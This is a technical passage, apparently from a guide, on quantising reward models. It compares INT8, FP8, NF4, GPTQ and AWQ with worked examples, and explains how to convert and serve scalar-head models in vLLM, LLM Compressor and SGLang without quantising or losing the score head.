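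NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* also pairs INT8 with SmoothQuant, though with a single scale for each activation tensor. Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows* lists SmoothQuant for activation quantisation. AMD's conversion toolkit, Quark, includes AutoSmoothQuant, a version of SmoothQuant that chooses the smoothing for each layer by minimising the squared error.

Red Hat's list doesn't include LLM.int8(), which is now found mainly in bitsandbytes, the library Dettmers and colleagues released it in. vLLM's hardware table still lists bitsandbytes as supported, but doesn't distinguish its 8-bit mode from its 4-bit modes.

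AMD and Red Hat also offer a newer method, which rotates the activations so that each outlier spreads over many channels. Quark's QuaRot option does this with a Hadamard transform, a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions. Spreading an activation of 60 evenly over 4,096 channels changes each one by only about 0.94.

### The same vector in FP8

FP8 needs less preparation because E4M3 values are closer together near zero. For the example token, the program multiplies every entry by 448/60, or 7.47, so that the outlier becomes 448, the E4M3 maximum. The third entry becomes 2.24, which rounds to the nearest E4M3 value, 2.25. Dividing by 7.47 then gives 0.301.

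| Method | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, one scale | 0.472 | −0.945 | 0.472 | 60 |
| INT8, outlier in 16 bits (LLM.int8()) | 0.498 | −0.800 | 0.302 | 60 |
| INT8 after smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.518 | −0.818 | 0.301 | 60 |
| FP8 E4M3, one scale | 0.502 | −0.804 | 0.301 | 60 |

An INT8 error can reach half a step, which is 1/254 of the largest entry, regardless of the size of the entry being rounded. In this example that is 0.24, nearly as large as the entry of 0.3. An E4M3 error is at most one sixteenth of the entry being rounded, unless that entry is smaller than about 1/29,000 of the largest. E4M3 has finer steps than INT8 for entries below one fourteenth of the largest entry, and coarser steps above that.

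Without the outlier, INT8 is more accurate than E4M3. It stores 0.5 as 0.498, while E4M3 stores it as 0.514. Most trained weights resemble this case. For normally distributed weights whose largest value is five standard deviations, the typical error is about 0.011 standard deviations in INT8 and about 0.027 in E4M3, more than twice as large. These errors affect every score the reward model produces.

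This helps to explain why two papers seem to disagree. Micikevicius and colleagues tested a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3-style model and found a perplexity of 8.51 at 16 bits, 10.29 in INT8 and 8.41 in E4M3. They used one scale per activation tensor and no smoothing, the conditions in which outliers reduce integer accuracy most. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) concludes that INT8 is more accurate for most well-behaved layers, but that FP8 can be more accurate where a layer has significant outliers. For difficult transformer layers, it recommends keeping activations at 16 bits or using quantisation-aware training. It also argues that FP8 circuits are less efficient to build, though this doesn't matter to someone who already owns an H100.

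Finer scales close the gap only if they separate the outliers from the small values. Per-token scales mostly don't, because the same channels contain outliers in nearly every token. Smoothing works if the weights can still be quantised accurately with the extra range, as they could in OPT and BLOOM.

### Choosing the FP8 scales

A program can set an activation scale in advance or while the model runs. To set a static scale, it runs sample text through the model and fixes the scale using the largest activation it records. If that activation is 30 and a later text produces 60, the value saturates and the model computes with 30. Unrepresentative samples reduce accuracy even when no value saturates. The static version of SmoothQuant lost 0.8 points on BLOOM, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the calibration statistics and the test texts.

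With dynamic scaling, the program sets the activation scale in each pass to match the largest activation, so dynamic FP8 needs no calibration data. The weights don't change, so the program can read their maxima from the model file. It then converts the scaled values to FP8 by plain rounding. Plain INT8 with dynamic scales needs no calibration data either, but it often needs SmoothQuant and GPTQ to be accurate, and both of those methods require calibration data.

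Dynamic scales take time to compute. In the A100 timings, SmoothQuant took 125 milliseconds with dynamic per-token scales and 112 with static ones. AMD's Quark tutorial uses static FP8 scales with 512 calibration texts and AutoSmoothQuant, but advises that dynamic quantisation is often more accurate. If accuracy still suffers, it suggests leaving sensitive layers unquantised, and its example skips one matrix in the first block.

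The other choice is how many values share a scale. vLLM offers these dynamic schemes at load time:

| Scheme | Weight scales | Activation scales |
|---|---|---|
| Per-tensor | one per matrix | one per tensor, or per token on some GPUs, such as Ada and Hopper |
| Per-channel | one per output | one per token |
| Per-block | one per 128 × 128 block | one per 128 channels of each token |

For prepared FP8 files, vLLM recommends per-channel weight scales with per-token activation scales, which it calls FP8_DYNAMIC. The main advantage of per-channel scales over a single weight scale is that one large weight can't coarsen the rounding of the whole matrix. Per-token activation scales also benefit a reward model, because each answer's rounding depends only on its own tokens. A dynamic per-tensor scale covers every token in the batch, so an outlier in one answer changes the rounding of all the others,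 much as in LLM.int8().

Block scales, which DeepSeek popularised, limit each outlier's effect to its own block. A token with 4,096 channels has 32 blocks of 128, so six outlier channels can affect at most six blocks. The GPU can apply these scales because it adds up 128 products at a time and scales each partial sum. Block scales don't improve the precision of small values in a block that contains an outlier.

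### What each route needs

All these methods normally leave the embedding table, the normalisation layers, the attention arithmetic (which combines information across tokens) and the running sums between layers at 16 bits or higher. When Micikevicius and colleagues also converted those sums to E4M3, with one shared range for the whole network, the perplexity of a 1.3B model rose from 10.19 to at least 12.59. Xiao and colleagues' own version of SmoothQuant also ran the attention arithmetic in INT8, whereas vLLM's recipes convert only the linear layers. Those recipes exclude the final vocabulary layer by name, so anyone converting a reward model has to exclude the scalar head separately.

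| Route | Calibration | Also stays in 16 bits | Hardware in vLLM | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain INT8, dynamic | none with plain rounding | nothing more | Turing to Hopper | outliers wipe out small activations |
| LLM.int8() | none | outlier channels | GPUs that bitsandbytes supports | slower than FP16 on many models |
| SmoothQuant INT8 | about 512 texts | nothing more | Turing to Hopper | unsuitable α or unrepresentative texts |
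| FP8, dynamic | none | nothing more | Ada and newer, MI300X | coarser weights than INT8 |
| FP8, static | about 512 texts | nothing more | Ada and newer, MI300X | large activations saturate |

On a GPU with FP8 arithmetic, dynamic per-token FP8 is the simplest option to try first, since it needs neither sample text nor smoothing. On an Ampere card, SmoothQuant with GPTQ gives fast INT8 scoring. Its calibration texts should be prompts with full answers, both good and bad, because the reward model will have to score both kinds. If speed doesn't matter and the model only has to fit into the card's memory, weight-only FP8 takes up the same space as INT8 and avoids the problem of activation outliers.

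## Four-bit formats: round-to-nearest, NF4, GPTQ and AWQ

At 4 bits, the main difficulty is rounding the weights. Round-to-nearest, NF4, GPTQ and AWQ quantise only the weights, so they avoid rounding the activation outliers that cause trouble in INT8. But they must round each weight to one of only 15 or 16 levels. In INT4 the rounding error can reach 7% of the largest weight in the group, compared with 0.4% in INT8. The four methods differ in where they place the levels and in whether they use sample text to find which errors do the most damage.

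### Round-to-nearest in groups

Round-to-nearest (RTN) rounds each weight separately, using one scale for each group of weights. It takes little longer than loading the file.

RTN's accuracy depends heavily on the group size. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that 4-bit RTN with a single scale per matrix row raised the perplexity of OPT-175B from 8.34 to 10.54, which is worse than the unquantised 13B model. The perplexity of the 66B model rose from 9.34 to 110, apparently because many units in its early layers are dead. With groups of 128 weights, the losses are usually small. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports a rise from 5.47 to 5.73 on Llama-2-7B and from 3.32 to 3.46 on Llama-2-70B, and calls RTN at this group size a strong baseline.

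Such crude rounding can work well even though every block adds new errors. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to NVFP4 without calibration and lost only 0.43 points of average accuracy over six benchmarks. When they did the same to a randomly initialised copy of the model, the rounding error in the weights was almost the same, but the error in the final hidden state was 5.5 times larger. In the trained model, the error that a block adds tends to oppose the error from earlier blocks, so the two partly cancel. When Chen and colleagues removed this cancellation from blocks 17 to 48, the relative error at the end rose almost threefold.

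A reward model keeps the blocks of the language model it started from, so it probably benefits from the same cancellation, although Chen and colleagues tested only text generators. Their other explanation depends on the vocabulary layer, which a scalar reward model lacks. Quantisation had rotated the hidden state by about 12 degrees on average by the time it reached that layer, but the layer's geometry largely preserved the scores of the highest-ranked tokens. Quantising a reward model to 4 bits may therefore distort its scores more than good benchmark results for a 4-bit text generator suggest.

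### NF4 and FP4 in bitsandbytes

The bitsandbytes library also rounds each weight to the nearest level, after scaling each block of 64 weights to the range from −1 to 1. It stores only the level's index for each weight. During scoring, the GPU looks the level up in a short table and multiplies it by the block's scale.

For NF4, *QLoRA* starts from the quantiles of a standard normal distribution and takes the midpoint of each neighbouring pair:

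q_i = ½ × [Q(i / (2^k + 1)) + Q((i + 1) / (2^k + 1))].

Q is the quantile function and k is the number of bits. Dividing by the largest level then scales the set to the range from −1 to 1. With an even number of levels, this formula doesn't produce an exact zero. *QLoRA* therefore builds the two halves separately, with eight levels for the negative half and nine for the positive half, and drops one of the two zeros. That leaves seven negative levels, zero and eight positive ones. The levels on either side of zero are −0.091 and 0.080, so two weights of equal size and opposite sign can have different rounding errors.

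Double quantisation compresses the block scales to 8 bits. Because the scales are all positive, *QLoRA* subtracts their mean before rounding, so that the values also use the negative half of the format. It found no loss in performance from double quantisation.

FP4 is a floating-point format with two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. In bitsandbytes, its levels, as fractions of the block's largest weight, are 0, 0.005, 0.167, 0.25, 0.333, 0.5, 0.667 and 1, plus their negatives. The 0.005 level is so close to zero that it is nearly useless, and the wide gap above it falls where weights are most common. In a typical block of normally distributed weights, about one in six rounds to zero or 0.005.

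For normally distributed weights, the typical rounding error is about 0.09 standard deviations in NF4, 0.11 in INT4 with groups of 128, and 0.12 in FP4. *QLoRA* measured the perplexity of models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters and reported an average of 27.41 with NF4, 31.07 with FP4 and 34.34 with INT4. NF4 is best on both measures. INT4 has a smaller rounding error than FP4 but worse perplexity, perhaps because real weights include more extreme values than a normal distribution does.

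Users can easily end up with FP4 by accident. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, `load_in_4bit=True` switches on 4-bit loading, and the documented defaults are FP4 and no double quantisation. Shewale and colleagues note the FP4 default and tested FP4 partly for that reason, though with double quantisation on. To get NF4, the user has to set `bnb_4bit_quant_type="nf4"`, as the example in Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes documentation* does. The arithmetic defaults to 32-bit floating point, which is slow, and the same documentation recommends BF16 on hardware that supports it. Reward models give users another reason to set the arithmetic format explicitly, because comparing original scores computed in BF16 with quantised scores computed in 32-bit would mix the effect of quantisation with the effect of different arithmetic.

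### GPTQ

RTN and NF4 make each weight as accurate as the format allows. GPTQ instead tries to keep the output of each layer accurate, and it accepts larger errors in individual weights to get there. For a layer with weight matrix W and calibration inputs X, where each column of X holds the activations of one token, it looks for the quantised matrix Ŵ that minimises

||WX − ŴX||²,

the squared change in output, added up over all outputs and all calibration tokens.

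Each row of W produces one output, so the sum splits into a separate problem for each row. If e is the error in one row, that row contributes e X Xᵀ eᵀ to the sum, so the calibration text affects the problem only through XXᵀ. The diagonal entries of XXᵀ show how large each input channel tends to be, and the off-diagonal entries show which channels rise and fall together. GPTQ uses the Hessian of the problem, H = 2XXᵀ, which is the same for every row.

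The program goes through the model one transformer block at a time:

1. It runs the calibration text through the block and adds up H for each layer. It also adds 1% of the average diagonal value to the diagonal, a precaution called damping that keeps the inverse of H stable.
2. It rounds the first column of W, which contains one weight from every row.
3. It adjusts all the columns it has not yet rounded, to compensate for the error it has just made. For a weight w_q, the adjustment is

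   δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (H⁻¹)_:,q.

4. It removes the rounded column from the problem and moves on to the next, until none are left.
5. It sends the calibration text through the quantised block to get the inputs for the next one. Later blocks can then compensate for errors made earlier, which Frantar and colleagues found noticeably better than using the original model's activations.

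An older method, Optimal Brain Quantization, used the same adjustment but chose the best order for quantising the weights in each row separately, which is too slow for models with billions of parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that in large layers almost any fixed order works about as well. If all rows follow the same order, they can share one inverse matrix, which reduces the computation by a factor of hundreds or thousands. With groups of 128 weights, GPTQ can also set each group's scale when it reaches that group, using the already adjusted weights.

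GPTQ did much better than RTN on the OPT models. With one scale per row, the 175B model had a perplexity of 8.37 with GPTQ and 10.54 with RTN, compared with 8.34 before quantisation. The 66B model, which RTN had ruined, had a perplexity of 9.55 with GPTQ.

### A row with two weights

Suppose a row contains the weights 0.54 and 0.43, and the INT4 grid has steps of 0.1. The calibration text has three tokens, with activations (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Adding up the products gives

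XXᵀ = [6 5; 5 6], so H = [12 10; 10 12] and H⁻¹ ≈ [0.273 −0.227; −0.227 0.273].

GPTQ rounds 0.54 to 0.5, an error of 0.04. The two channels tend to be large together, so raising the second weight can make up for most of what the first one lost. The adjustment is −0.04 / 0.273 × (−0.227) = +0.033, which takes the second weight from 0.43 to 0.463. It then rounds to 0.5, where RTN would have rounded it to 0.4. (Damping would change the adjustment only slightly, so the example leaves it out.)

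| | Original | RTN | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Output for (1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Output for (2, 1) | 1.51 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Output for (1, 2) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Squared weight error | – | 0.0025 | 0.0065 |
| Squared output error | – | 0.0270 | 0.0110 |

GPTQ moves the weights further from the originals than round-to-nearest (RTN) does, but keeps the outputs closer. Shewale and colleagues saw the same thing in real reward models when they ran 32 prompts through three Skywork models and compared the two methods on the first eight quantised layers. GPTQ had the lower output error in every layer, typically by a factor of three to five.

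### AWQ

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) also uses sample text, but draws less information from it. The method began with an experiment on which weights matter. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits. Choosing those channels at random didn't help (24.23), and choosing the ones with the largest weights barely did (22.37). Choosing the ones that multiply the largest activations lowered perplexity to 11.39.

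A mixture of 3-bit and 16-bit weights is awkward for a GPU, so AWQ instead protects the important channels with SmoothQuant's rescaling. It multiplies their weights by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching activations by s. Unlike SmoothQuant, AWQ never rounds the activations, so the rescaling only has to reduce the weight errors where the activations are large.

For example, a weight of 0.34 might be in a group whose largest weight is 0.70, so the INT4 step is 0.10. If the activation in its channel is 10, the correct product is 3.4. RTN stores the weight as 0.3 and gets 3.0, an error of 0.4. Scaling by s = 2 doubles the weight to 0.68, which rounds to 0.7, and halves the activation to 5. The product is then 3.5, an error of 0.1.

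This example is more favourable than most, but scaling also reduces the error on average. If the step is Δ, the rounding error in the product is Δ × r × x, where x is the activation and r is the distance to the nearest integer, about 0.25 on average. After scaling, the error is Δ′ × r′ × x / s, where Δ′ is the new step and r′ is the new distance. Since r′ also averages about 0.25, the expected error shrinks by a factor of s as long as the step stays the same.

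The step grows if s is too large. With s = 4, the weight becomes 1.36, the largest in its group. The step then rises from 0.10 to 0.19, so every other weight in the group is rounded more coarsely. Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off by scaling up the top 1% of channels in the 3-bit OPT-6.7B. Perplexity fell from 23.54 to 11.92 at s = 2, then rose to 12.36 at s = 4, where the step had changed in 21% of cases.

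AWQ therefore searches for the factors. For each channel it sets

s = (average size of the channel's activations)^α

and tries 20 values of α between 0 and 1, keeping the one that changes the layer's output least on the calibration text. α = 0 means no scaling at all, so plain rounding is always among the candidates. The program also tries clipping the largest weights to get a finer step for the rest. As in SmoothQuant, it can usually fold the division by s into the preceding operation.

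### Accurate outputs and inaccurate margins

GPTQ and AWQ are designed to preserve the outputs of individual layers. A reward model's preferences depend on differences between scores, which neither method measures.

The two-weight row can serve as a small scalar head, with final hidden states (2, 1) for answer a and (1, 2) for answer b. The original scores are 1.51 and 1.40, so answer a leads by 0.11. RTN lowers both scores by about the same amount, to 1.40 and 1.30, and answer a still leads by 0.10. GPTQ keeps answer a's score almost unchanged at 1.50 but raises answer b's to 1.50, so the two answers tie. Yet GPTQ's total squared error in the scores, the quantity it tries to minimise, is less than half of RTN's.

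If the scores change by e_a and e_b, the squared change in margin is

(e_a − e_b)² = e_a² + e_b² − 2 e_a e_b.

GPTQ and AWQ are designed to shrink terms like e_a² and e_b². They do nothing to keep the last term large, even though errors shared by two answers don't affect the preference. A smaller output error should still help more often than not, because it limits how far the margin can move. But on one of the Skywork models, GPTQ reversed more preferences than RTN despite its smaller layer errors. A quantiser could instead tune its scales to preserve the margins.

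### How the methods compare

Lin and colleagues compared the INT4 methods on the same models, all with groups of 128. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | 16-bit | RTN | GPTQ | GPTQ, reordered | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 5.96 | 6.22 | 5.83 | 5.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.73 | 5.69 | 5.63 | 5.60 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 4.98 | 4.98 | 4.99 | 4.97 |
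| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.42 | 3.43 | 3.41 |

AWQ scores best in every row, but its own developers took these measurements, and the methods are nearly tied on the larger models. Group scales already prevent most of the quality loss that GPTQ reversed in the OPT models.

"Reordered" means that GPTQ first quantises the columns that are multiplied by the largest activations, while many other columns can still be adjusted to compensate for the errors. On LLaMA-7B, GPTQ did worse than RTN without reordering and better with it. The setting is worth checking in any conversion script, because an older edition of Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows it switched off by default.

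| Method | Sample text | Conversion time | GPU routines in vLLM | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTN, INT4 | none | seconds to minutes | Marlin | treats all weights as equally important |
| NF4 | none | while loading | bitsandbytes | same as RTN, and FP4 is the default |
| GPTQ | 128 segments of 2,048 tokens in the original paper | about 10 minutes for 7B, 4 hours for 175B | Marlin | can overfit the sample text |
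| AWQ | as few as 16 sequences | usually minutes for 7B | Marlin | large factors coarsen the rest of the group |

The GPTQ times are for a single A100. The GPU doesn't need enough memory for the whole model, because GPTQ only has to load one block at a time.

RTN, GPTQ and AWQ all produce the same kind of file, with 4-bit integers and a scale for each group, so the choice between them has little effect on scoring speed. One small difference is that AWQ stores a zero point for each group by default, according to the *Transformers documentation*, while GPTQ is symmetric by default. Outside vLLM, AWQ has two versions of its routines, GEMM and GEMV. Hugging Face's *Quantize Transformers models* recommends GEMM for batches of about eight or more, which suits scoring, and GEMV for smaller ones.

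NF4 is a strong choice for a first trial because it takes one line of settings and no calibration data. An operator who plans to serve the model through vLLM for months has more reason to prepare a GPTQ or AWQ file. Shewale and colleagues tested RTN, NF4, FP4 and GPTQ on reward models but not AWQ, so AWQ's advantage on reward models is a guess based on results from text generators.

### Choosing calibration text for a reward model

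The original GPTQ experiments used random excerpts from web pages as calibration text. In use, a reward model instead receives a prompt and an answer in a chat template, with special tokens that mark the turns. The scalar head takes its input from the last token, which is often one of those markers. If the calibration text has no markers, the activations at the position that determines the score do not affect how the weights are quantised.

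The best calibration text is therefore a sample of what the model will score, in the template it was trained with. Most scalar models need complete conversations, including the answer. A process reward model needs solutions with its step markers in place. A generative judge needs the full judging prompt with both answers, preferably in both orders.

The calibration sample should include bad answers as well as good ones, because a preference depends on how the hidden states of two answers differ, and good answers alone cover only one side of that difference. Public preference datasets are convenient because they already pair a chosen answer with a rejected one for each prompt. Shewale and colleagues took their chat pairs from one of these, UltraFeedback. They kept all their calibration pairs separate from every test set, since any overlap could make the quantised model look better than it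 is.

Length also matters because GPTQ's sum gives every token equal weight, so an answer of 2,000 tokens has twenty times the influence of one with 100. A calibration sample full of long essays will mostly tune the model for long essays. Truncation is a worse problem, because a conversion script that cuts every text at 512 tokens removes the end of each longer answer, including the token that produces the score. It is better to raise the limit or leave out the few answers that exceed it.

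GPTQ needs enough calibration tokens to estimate how thousands of channels vary together. The widest layer input in an 8B Qwen3 model has 12,288 channels. With fewer tokens than that, XXᵀ contains no information about some combinations of channels, and only the damping keeps the calculation stable. Frantar and colleagues' 128 segments come to about 262,000 tokens, about as many as 500 conversations of 500 tokens. AWQ needs less data because it estimates only one average per channel. On OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, AWQ reached a better perplexity with 16 sequences than GPTQ did with 192.

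Shewale and colleagues used the same mixture of calibration text throughout, so the evidence that the choice of text matters comes from text-generating models. Lin and colleagues calibrated a 3-bit version of OPT-6.7B on either medical abstracts from PubMed or emails from Enron, then measured its perplexity on both.

| Calibrated on | Tested on | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | PubMed | 32.48 | 32.56 |
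| Enron | PubMed | 34.81 | 33.16 |
| Enron | Enron | 45.52 | 44.57 |
| PubMed | Enron | 50.41 | 45.07 |

Calibrating on the wrong text worsened GPTQ's results by 2.3 to 4.9 points and AWQ's by only 0.5 to 0.6. This is consistent with how the methods work, since GPTQ adjusts individual weights to fit the calibration sample, while AWQ only sets a scaling factor for each channel. The effect is probably smaller at 4 bits, where there is less error to redistribute.

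A test on Python problems suggests the same weakness. CodeLlama-7B solved 38.5% of them at the first attempt before quantisation. At 4 bits, it solved 32.0% with GPTQ, 37.5% with RTN and 40.6% with AWQ. AWQ can hardly have improved the model, so a difference of a couple of points must be noise, but GPTQ's loss of 6.5 points is larger.

Even two random calibration samples from the same source can give different results. For text generators, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) specifies 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ conversions of four models, with several calibration samples each, to test whether accuracy varies more between samples than between methods. The same design works for a reward model, with reversed preferences in place of accuracy. If three GPTQ conversions from three samples differ from one another as much as GPTQ differs from AWQ, a single conversion of each can't show which method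 is better.

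## Converting and serving a model with a scalar head

Most conversion examples are for text generators. They load a model with a vocabulary layer, `lm_head`, and keep that layer at 16 bits. A scalar reward model has a scalar head instead, usually called `score`. Copying one of these examples unchanged can quantise the head by accident, or lose it and produce random scores.

### The steps in order

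1. Score a few hundred answer pairs or more with the 16-bit model. Save the scores, the token numbers of every text, the batch size and the library versions.
2. Load the model with the class it was published for, which for most scalar models is `AutoModelForSequenceClassification` in Transformers.
3. Print the names of the model's layers, find the head and add its name to the quantiser's ignore list.
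4. Run the calibration text through the model, if the method needs any.
5. Export the quantised model together with its tokeniser and chat template.
6. Reload the exported files in the program that will serve them.
7. Score the saved token sequences again and compare the results pair by pair.

The first step requires a machine that can hold the 16-bit model, but it only has to be run once. A rented GPU is enough, or Transformers can keep part of the model in system RAM, which is slow.

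In LLM Compressor, one function covers steps 4 and 5. Red Hat describes `oneshot` as taking a model, a calibration dataset and a recipe, and its example uses 512 samples of up to 4,096 tokens. For a reward model and 4-bit GPTQ, the core of the script would be:

```python
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    "Skywork/Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B", torch_dtype="auto")
recipe = GPTQModifier(targets="Linear", scheme="W4A16", ignore=["score"])
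oneshot(model=model, dataset=conversations, recipe=recipe,
        num_calibration_samples=512, max_seq_length=4096,
        output_dir="./reward-w4a16")
```

The script differs from the usual example in its model class and its ignore list. The 4-bit recipe in Red Hat's *LLM Compressor 0.7.0 release recap* (2025) loads a Llama text generator with `AutoModelForCausalLM`. If a user loads a Skywork reward model that way, Transformers drops the `score` weights, because a text generator has no place for them. If the user then loads the exported file as a classifier, Transformers creates a new head with random weights. It warns about newly initialised weights, but the model still returns scores that look normal. Accuracy near 50% on the reference pairs is a typical sign of this mistake.

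Red Hat's *LLM Compressor 0.9.0* (2026) introduces `model_free_ptq`, which converts a model to FP8 without the Transformers model definition that `oneshot` normally needs. The user therefore doesn't have to choose a model class, but still has to exclude the head from the conversion.

### Why the head needs its own exclusion

The LLM Compressor FAQ in vLLM's documentation advises quantising all linear layers except `lm_head`, because the last layer is sensitive to rounding. The same reasoning applies to `score`, the last layer of a scalar reward model. However, a recipe with `targets="Linear"` and `ignore=["lm_head"]` still selects `score` for quantisation, because the model has no layer named `lm_head`.

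Quantising the head of a typical 8B model would save only about 6 kilobytes and could reduce accuracy considerably. INT4 rounding with groups of 128 typically shifts each weight by about 11% of the weights' standard deviation. If the differences between hidden states pointed in random directions, rounding the head alone would change margins by about a tenth of their normal spread. Shewale and colleagues measured a change of that size in the 8B Qwen-based model after converting it to NF4. The real effect of rounding the head is probably smaller, because training aligns the head with the differences that matter, but so small a saving hardly justifies any loss of accuracy.

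A 4-bit head can also stop the model from loading. INT4 files pack eight weights into each 32-bit number, and the GPU routines that read them compute many outputs at once. Marlin, for instance, computes outputs in blocks whose width is a multiple of 64. A layer with one output can't fill a block, so vLLM may have no routine that can run it.

The ignore list also matters when serving the model, because vLLM builds the `score` layer according to the quantisation settings in the exported `config.json`. If the head's weights are saved in 16-bit but the settings don't list `score` as an exception, vLLM prepares a packed layer that the weights won't fit. The ignore list in `config.json` should therefore include `score`, regardless of the settings in the conversion script.

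Bitsandbytes can wrongly quantise the scalar head without an error message, because NF4 stores weights in blocks of 64 regardless of the layer's shape. Transformers normally skips a model's last layer when it loads the model through bitsandbytes, but users who pass their own list of layers to skip should include `score`. To check that the head was not quantised, users can print `model.score` after loading. The output should show `Linear`, not `Linear4bit` or `Linear8bitLt`.

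### Models that keep the score elsewhere

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward has no `score` layer. NVIDIA's example loads it as a text generator, generates a single token and reads the reward from that token's logits. Its scalar head is effectively part of `lm_head`, so the standard ignore list is correct for this model.

Serving it is harder. vLLM runs reward models in "pooling" mode, which returns numbers computed from the hidden states instead of text. For models converted with its reward adapter, an older version of vLLM's pooling code deleted `lm_head`, skipped its weights in the file and returned each token's hidden state. For Nemotron, that means thousands of numbers per token and no reward. Newer code doesn't build `lm_head` in pooling mode either, but a setting called `classifier_from_token` can copy the rows for chosen tokens from `lm_head` into a `score` layer. The code describes this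 for rerankers, which are models that sort search results. It might work for Nemotron if the user names the token whose logit holds the reward, but that is a guess from the code.

The other option is to serve Nemotron as a text generator and request the logits. By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities, which are logits minus a number that differs from text to text. Subtracting one answer's log-probability from another's therefore doesn't give the margin. Setting `logprobs_mode` to `raw_logits` makes vLLM return the logits instead. vLLM also returns values for at most 20 tokens unless the user raises `max_logprobs`, and the token that holds the reward may not be among them.

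Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B has a head with two linear layers, `score.0` and `score.2`. An ignore list that matches exact names will miss both if it contains only `score`, so the recipe needs a pattern such as `re:score.*`. `score.0` has 67 million weights, but keeping it at 16 bits takes only 134 MB. vLLM's automatic conversion assumes a single linear layer, but vLLM has a separate class for this model. That class returns a value for every token, and the user has to take the value at the end of the answer.

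Some process reward models also use the vocabulary layer. For math-shepherd-mistral-7b-prm, the user has to tell vLLM which token marks the end of a step and which tokens' outputs to return. An incorrect token ID can produce a wrong score without an error message.

### Layers that can't be split evenly

Serving programs often split each layer of a large model across several GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. With 4-bit weights, each GPU must receive whole groups of them, because the weights in a group share a scale.

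Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is built on Qwen2.5-72B, in which the middle of each block is 29,568 channels wide, or 231 groups of 128. Splitting these groups evenly would put 115.5 on each of two GPUs, or 57.75 on each of four. The example command in *Reward Models*, from the documentation for SGLang, an open-source serving program similar to vLLM, runs this reward model on four GPUs. The command suits the 16-bit model, but a 4-bit version with groups of 128 can't be divided evenly across them.

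There are several ways round this:

- Use a single 48 GB card, which has room for the whole 4-bit model.
- Use groups of 64, which give 462 groups and divide evenly between two GPUs, though not four.
- Pad the layers with zeros to a width of 29,696 before quantising. That makes 232 groups, which divide evenly between two, four or eight GPUs, and the added channels don't change the output.
- Give each GPU a different set of whole blocks, known as pipeline parallelism, which vLLM supports for this model class.

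INT8 and FP8 with one scale per output avoid the problem because they have no groups along the split, but FP8 with 128 × 128 blocks still has it.

### Overflow on cards without BF16

Turing cards such as the T4 have to use FP16, which has a maximum value of 65,504. Some models produce activations above this maximum, which overflow to infinity and can then turn the score into NaN (not a number).

vLLM refuses to run Gemma 2, Gemma 3, GLM-4 and PLaMo 2 models in FP16, citing numerical instability. This affects GRM-gemma2-2B, one of the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, which would otherwise fit easily on a T4. Converting its weights to 4 bits wouldn't help, because the activations would stay in FP16. The remaining option is 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower and doubles the memory that activations need.

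A model can also end up running in FP16 by accident on newer cards. By default, vLLM uses FP16 for models saved in 32 bits, and its documentation recommends FP16 for AWQ. For a Gemma-based reward model, the user should set `bfloat16` explicitly.

A script that checks whether the chosen answer scores higher will count a NaN score as an ordinary wrong answer, because a greater-than comparison with NaN is always false. The script should stop if any score is NaN.

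### Serving the converted model

vLLM's *Reward* gives working examples for both offline scoring and a server. Offline, the user calls `LLM.encode` with `pooling_task="classify"`. The server starts with `vllm serve` and `--runner pooling`, and clients send texts to its `/pooling` address. Older scripts often call `LLM.reward`, which vLLM plans to remove in version 0.23.

SGLang needs the `--is-embedding` option to serve a reward model. Its documentation lists several large reward models, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, but doesn't cover quantised versions, so a trial load should come before any long conversion job.

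| Program | Use | Setting for a scalar head | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers with bitsandbytes | offline scoring in 8-bit, NF4 or FP4 | `AutoModelForSequenceClassification` | `model.score` is still `Linear` |
| LLM Compressor | making INT4, INT8 and FP8 files | `ignore=["score"]` | the head appears in the exported ignore list |
| vLLM | serving and offline scoring | `--runner pooling` | outputs are raw scores |
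| SGLang | serving | `--is-embedding` | the quantised file loads |

A dedicated server may not be worth the effort. vLLM's *Pooling Models* describes support for pooling models as mainly a convenience and doesn't guarantee that they will run faster than in Transformers. Scalar models plausibly won't, because they gain nothing from vLLM's fast decoding. An operator who scores a dataset once a week can stay with Transformers.

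vLLM can change the scores after the head has computed them. For models that it converts to classifiers, it returns probabilities by default, which it gets by applying a softmax to the outputs. A softmax over a single output is always 1, whatever the score. Programs often use a sigmoid for one-output models instead, which keeps the order but squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any score above about 17.3 is exactly 1, so all the best answers would tie. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, a model that finds personal data in text, turns this step off with `--pooler-config '{"use_activation": false}'`. The same setting should return the raw scores of a reward model. If every score from the server lies between 0 and 1, something is still transforming them.

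### Score changes that don't come from quantisation

If the scores in steps 1 and 7 differ, rounded weights may not be the cause. The first thing to check is the text that reaches the model. vLLM's server accepts either a plain string or a list of chat messages. The server can format chat messages itself, but a plain string reaches the model without a chat template unless the client has added one. The offline example scores bare fragments such as "Hello, my name is", which shows that the software works but isn't a good example of real scoring.

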